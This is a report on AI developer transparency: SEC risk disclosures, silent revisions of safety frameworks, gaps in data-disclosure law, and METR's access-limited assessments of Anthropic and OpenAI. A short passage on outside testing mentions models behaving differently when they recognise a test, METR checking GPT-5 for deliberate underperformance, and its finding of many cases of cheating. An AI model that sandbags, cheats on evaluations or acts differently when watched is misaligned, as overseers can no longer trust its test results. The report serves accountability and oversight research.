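Companies that sell shares to the US public must describe their main risks in filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and they can be sued if the filings mislead. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used these filings to check whether companies had warned of the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

Researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had supplied or used the AI systems involved. They used a language model to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, and its labels largely agreed with those of a human checker. For the 1,901 incidents with filings from both before and after the event, the researchers checked whether the earlier and later filings warned of that type of risk.

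| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disclosed at its next filing | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed at its next filing | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents (950) involved a type of risk that the company disclosed neither beforehand nor afterwards. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but in only 2 per cent of harms to social systems, such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power.

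This is partly explained by the rule that companies must disclose financially material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important in deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Harm to others counts only if it could cost the company enough to matter. Crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance can lead to recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, and Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk type before 93 per cent of its incidents. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80 per cent. This threatened the sites' income but posed little danger to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and neither the filing before the changes nor the one after covered that type of risk.

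A gap like this could arise by chance because some companies list more risks than others. To test for that, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, 54 per cent of system failures and 29 per cent of social harms fell under a type that the company had already disclosed, compared with 62 and 1 per cent in the actual data.

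Coverage has improved. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in the company's filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But companies don't seem to be learning from particular failures. After an incident of a type it had not disclosed, a company added that type to its filings in only 9 per cent of cases. Companies instead began to add AI risks at around the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or less than 2 per cent.

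The 50 per cent coverage figure is based on a lenient count, because even a vague sentence can qualify as a match. A warning that a company's AI may produce inaccurate results, for example, would cover thousands of different errors. When incidents were matched by seven broad categories of risk instead of 24 types, 42 per cent still had no match. The study also leaves out companies that did not file with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Since the databases rely on news coverage, the sample is skewed towards large companies that reporters already watch.

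The study's data cannot show whether an undisclosed harm cost the company nothing or the company hid the cost. They also don't show that the filings broke the law, since a company can follow the investor rule fully and still leave out most of what a safety committee would want to know.

Allmendinger and colleagues favour adding "impact materiality", under which companies would also disclose risks to other people, even if these never cost the company anything. Alternatively, authorities could fine companies for such harms, which would make the harms matter to investors. Fines might lead companies to disclose more types of risk, but they would not make the descriptions more detailed. The mine-safety law discussed earlier avoided both problems by naming the records that companies had to include, whether or not investors would have thought them important. A similar rule for AI could require a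 list of incidents.

### Do the reasons for withholding hold up?

Developers mostly say they withhold information to protect trade secrets or security. Anthropic gave the same answer to 27 of the index's 100 questions, saying the information was proprietary and kept private to protect its competitive position and intellectual property. Google gave more specific reasons: details of its training data could help people plant harmful material where the company would collect it, and figures on computing power could help rivals work out its methods.

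Protecting trade secrets is a plausible reason for developers not to disclose computing power, model design and the exact mix of training data. IBM and Writer published such details, but their models cost roughly $10 million and $7–8 million to build, so their figures may be worth less to a rival than Google's would be. Developers may also withhold information about data because of lawsuits. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over copyright, and Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion. Wan and colleagues think such lawsuits discourage disclosure, although a company would find it awkward to give that reason.

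Concerns about security and misuse justify withholding some details, such as the questions in a test on biological weapons or the exact rules that trigger a monitor, but not silence about the whole subject. Eight of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Google, publicly described in general terms how they protect their models from theft.

None of these reasons explains why a company would leave out the number of attempts in a test or whether the safeguards were on. Those facts would help a rival or criminal very little, and the published score is hard to interpret without them. It is also unclear what secret Google, Meta and xAI protect by not naming the outside groups they hire to test for risks, when five other companies name theirs. Wan and colleagues found that privacy policies at Amazon, Google, Meta and others do not say whether a user's deleted data is also removed from the training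 set, and it is just as unclear what secret that omission protects.

The case for disclosing usage figures is less clear, because a precise count of tasks could reveal how well a product is selling. But a developer could round the number or give it only to a regulator, and either would be enough to estimate a rough failure rate.

Google gave a different reason for not reporting the environmental effects of training, saying that the industry has no standard method for measuring them. Here the lack of a standard is holding back the disclosure that supporters of transparency expect to produce one. IBM and Writer published their energy and water use anyway, so a company can report a figure and explain its method even when the industry has not agreed on one.

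## Can developers' own reports be checked?

Outsiders can check parts of a developer's report by comparing it with earlier versions or by testing the model it describes. But checking claims about training, internal use and unpublished failures requires records that the developer holds. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving outside assessors regular access to some of these records, though both companies can redact what the assessors publish.

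### Do developers say what they changed?

Developers often revise their frontier AI frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) tested whether they tell readers what has changed. Zhu collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks, along with any changelog, announcement or marked-up copy that explained a revision. Seven of the developers had published at least two versions, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 pairs of consecutive versions.

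A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how binding it was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. The "silent revision rate" is the share of material changes that the developer did not identify in its own account.

Some accounts mention a group of commitments without explaining how they changed. The strict rate counts these partly announced changes as silent, and the lenient rate does not. Eight of the 12 pairs came with an account of the revision. The other four were all from xAI, which had published no account. Those eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which developers left 118 out of their accounts and partly announced 134. The strict rate is 64 per cent (252 ÷ 392) and the lenient rate is 30 per cent (118 ÷ 392).

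OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". The next version had only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention the difference in any of the 12 items in its changelog. Google DeepMind removed a figure, "e.g. 2x", from its threshold for AI that substantially accelerates AI research, while announcing that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Meta was more open, stating in its changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

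Of the changes to existing commitments, 75 per cent weakened or removed a commitment or, in a few cases, moved it to another document. Developers also added 173 commitments, so this does not prove that the frameworks became weaker overall. On the strict reading, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures are almost the same, at 33 and 30 per cent. Developers were about equally likely to mention the subject of a weakening or a strengthening, but less likely to say clearly that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one.

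A Claude model helped with the first round of coding, and Claude models did all the repeat coding. Zhu, who had written the coding rules, settled the disagreements, and no second person coded the changes independently. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64 per cent, but the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30. The rate also depends on what counts as one change. Grouping changes by section of the document gave a strict rate of 49 per cent. An omission does not show that a company meant to hide anything.

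### Giving reasons and listing changes

California requires a large developer to publish its reasons for a material change to its framework, and the EU's Code of Practice calls for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Neither requires a list of every commitment that changed, and a developer can justify dozens of changes with one general reason.

Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months of how to improve its framework. In the new version, it promises one at least every 12 months. The changelog entry, "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", gives a reason for the change but doesn't show whether the discussions will become more or less frequent.

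Longer explanations don't solve the problem. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on version 3.0 of its framework, including a long account of why it had loosened some commitments. On the strict reading, it still left 58 of the 86 material changes unannounced, including the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit, does part of this automatically. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions, but not for version 3.0. Zhu checked one of them and found that it marked all five material changes, while the accompanying notes failed to identify two. The redline did not make clear whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the commitment.

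Readers also need the old text to check a list of changes. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't compare them. In 2025 Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number. The new file no longer covered models that matched but did not exceed the most advanced ones.

These gaps affect auditors as well as readers. An auditor who works only from the current framework will treat every weakened commitment as the standard. There is no sign yet that California's law has helped. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions published before the law took effect and 67 per cent for the five published afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

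### Why disclosure rules miss their aims

A complete and accurate disclosure can still be useless to the people it is meant to help. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes three gaps in laws on AI training data, including the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their data.

The "specification gap" is the gap between a law's aim and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their training data include personal information, but someone cannot learn from a "yes" whether a company trained a model on their blog. They would need a tool for checking whether a particular document was in the data, and no current law requires one. Similarly, a general description of how a developer cleaned its data does not show whether the data contained a benchmark's test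 questions.

The "enforcement gap" is the difference between what a law requires and what companies are made to do. Shen and colleagues point out that US regulators rarely check nutrition labels, which supporters of AI transparency often hold up as a model. In random samples from 1994, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. These figures are too old to show how accurate labels are today, but they show that a compulsory label can be wrong for years without much consequence.

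AB 2013 may be even harder to enforce, because it names no enforcement agency and sets no standard format. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's general unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. But admitting that it trained on copyrighted books might expose a developer to a far more expensive lawsuit, like the one Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, so the developer could reasonably decide that a vague summary carries less financial risk.

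The "impact gap" appears when companies comply without improving their conduct. When US law made food companies declare sesame as an allergen, more products began to list it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for over-reporting than for under-reporting. Some bakers added sesame to their bread, which left people with the allergy fewer products to choose from. An AI developer could similarly list thousands of data sources without showing which mattered, or describe them all as "publicly available online content".

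Consumers also can't put pressure on developers if every good model comes from similar data. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosures for journalists, researchers and non-profit groups who can interpret them. This fits experience in other industries, where investors and community groups often used disclosures more than ordinary customers did. For AI, the three gaps are mostly predictions based on the text of the laws and experience with other disclosures, and nobody has yet measured their size.

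### What can outsiders find out by testing?

Anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark, try to get past the safeguards, or check whether the model behaves as its system card describes. They need the same version and settings, which developers do not always publish.

Testing is much less useful for checking claims about training data. A model can memorise a text without repeating it when asked, so failing to extract the text does not prove that it was absent. A model can also complete, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data. A tester who gets a model to recite a benchmark question therefore has evidence, but not proof, that the question was in the training data. Questioning a model will not reveal whether people agreed to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned.

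Outsiders can't learn from testing a model how many failures the developer found and left out of the report, or how many versions it tried before publishing a score. Only logs and test records can show that. Staff with access to those records could also see whether the developer followed its own framework before releasing the model.

Even a model's abilities can be hard to judge from outside, because the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. When the research group METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to read the model's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading, but METR had to take those answers partly on trust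 because they were also self-reported.

METR (2026) relied even more on the developer when it assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and let METR interview a member of staff. METR also ran a small number of its own tests during ten working days of access to the model. An evaluation like this can reveal contradictions in a developer's account, but it would probably miss information the developer had carefully left out.

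### METR and Anthropic's August report

The difference between public statements and internal records became clear in November 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers several dangers, including AI that speeds up the development of more powerful AI, for which Anthropic has an early-warning threshold. The report includes Claude's review of its misalignment section, which does not replace an outside check, but METR also saw a private version.

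*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

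Anthropic's public Risk Report understated how much AI was accelerating progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found that the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

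METR published a broader study on November 5, the same day as its review. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

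*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding internal records of recent unreleased models raised the measured acceleration on Anthropic's main index from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Someone who looked only at released models could have argued that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace.

But internal opinions can be misleading too. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in its May review of the company's February risk report, citing research showing that well-calibrated answers are hard to get from such surveys. It also objected that the report had overlooked the danger of AI speeding up research before it could do all of the research itself. Anthropic planned changes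 to the report, so METR wrote one review of the existing text and another that took the expected changes into account. Outside review can therefore improve a report even if the reviewer cannot order a correction.

### Who controls what assessors publish?

METR's terms with Anthropic changed quickly over the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced new terms that gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

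| Work | Evidence | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Mostly information from Anthropic, plus a few METR tests | Anthropic could edit the text; METR approved the final version |
| Review of misalignment risks at Anthropic (October) | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
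| Study of research speed at Anthropic (November) | Internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors (from November) | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

Removing the veto is an important improvement, because a company with a veto can suppress an unfavourable review. But a company can also weaken a review by limiting what the assessors see. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information during the November study, although it gave METR more access than METR had expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. Earlier in the year, OpenAI had restricted the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach to 18 days of activity.

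Redaction can also leave readers unable to check a conclusion. METR states in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible and also matters for safety, since faster rivals are part of the danger the study was about. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

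Under the terms of the study, METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether its findings depended on that evidence. It published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. Reviewers who have seen both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document can tell readers whether the redactions matter without revealing what was removed. METR had already done this in March, when it saw the unredacted text and commented on the cuts in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026).

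Redactions do not always matter much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the redacted information was important to its conclusions. The study of research speed was a harder case because its key evidence was also commercially valuable.

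Delays are a particular problem because AI changes so fast. METR published its review of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, almost four months later. By then Anthropic's staff were using newer models. If OpenAI asks for more time before publication, its assessors' findings could be out of date before anyone outside reads them.

### How assessment compares with financial audit

American companies that sell shares to the public must have independent accountants audit their yearly accounts. The auditors compare a sample of transactions with invoices and bank records, then give an opinion on whether the accounts follow accounting rules. They don't publish these records, so readers of an audit also rely on evidence they cannot see.

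Readers have more reason to trust a financial auditor's opinion than an AI assessor's. Auditors must hold a licence and work to common standards, and another body inspects them. If a company withholds important records, the auditor must qualify the opinion or refuse to give one. AI assessors don't yet have comparable rules, and they had to invent many of their measurements. METR's main estimate from the benchmark index was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

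An accounting audit is also compulsory, while Anthropic and OpenAI chose to invite their assessors and could stop doing so. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners have legal authority to see a bank's records, while METR has access only by agreement. Illinois will make audits of the largest AI developers compulsory from 2028, although its law leaves the auditing standards to the profession.

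Auditors have their own conflict of interest, since the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. After Enron collapsed, Congress limited the other services that auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect audit firms. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its November study but received free use of Anthropic's models. METR also depends on Anthropic for future access, which could make it reluctant to publish harsh criticism. It still disputed the August report, which is evidence that this dependence had not silenced it.

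Congress could demand records that a voluntary assessor cannot publish. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks it should read METR's full report. Members and their staff could then examine the redacted evidence in private. They would probably need technical help to judge it, and a leak could give rivals the information that Anthropic wanted to protect.

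### Employees and false statements

An assessor has to know which records to ask for, but an employee may already know that a test took place and was left out of the published report. Shen and colleagues expect that some false statements about training data will come to light only through complaints from people such as data workers and suppliers.

SB 53 protects staff who report serious dangers or report that a developer has broken the law. It forbids contracts that stop staff from making either kind of report, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff need this protection because employers have used contracts to keep people quiet. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later released them from these terms.

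Whistleblowers are still an unreliable source of evidence for standards. They tend to report what shocks them, so their reports can't show how common a problem is. Employees may also miss a misleading figure or work outside the small group that the AI law covers. California's general employment law protects other workers who report illegal conduct, but leaving facts out of a system card is often legal.

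SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about whether a large developer is following its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the law, and would need some way to learn that a statement was false, such as an employee's report or an auditor's finding.

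Competitors can act as another check. The federal Lanham Act lets a company sue a rival whose misleading advertising harms it, and rivals may have expertise that government lawyers lack. Shen and colleagues cite the juice maker POM Wonderful, which sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry that contained only 0.3 per cent pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 only that the suit could go ahead, and a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016, although Shen and colleagues describe the suit as successful. It is also unclear whether a statement in an AI system card counts as advertising. Developers may hesitate to sue each other if the case would expose their own tests and data.

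Bans on false statements are most useful when the law also requires companies to disclose specific facts, because a company can avoid a false statement by being vague or saying nothing. Anthropic's wording in August would be difficult to challenge, since its central estimate was below two. If the law had required Anthropic to publish that estimate and its range of uncertainty, readers could have seen how close the company was to its threshold.
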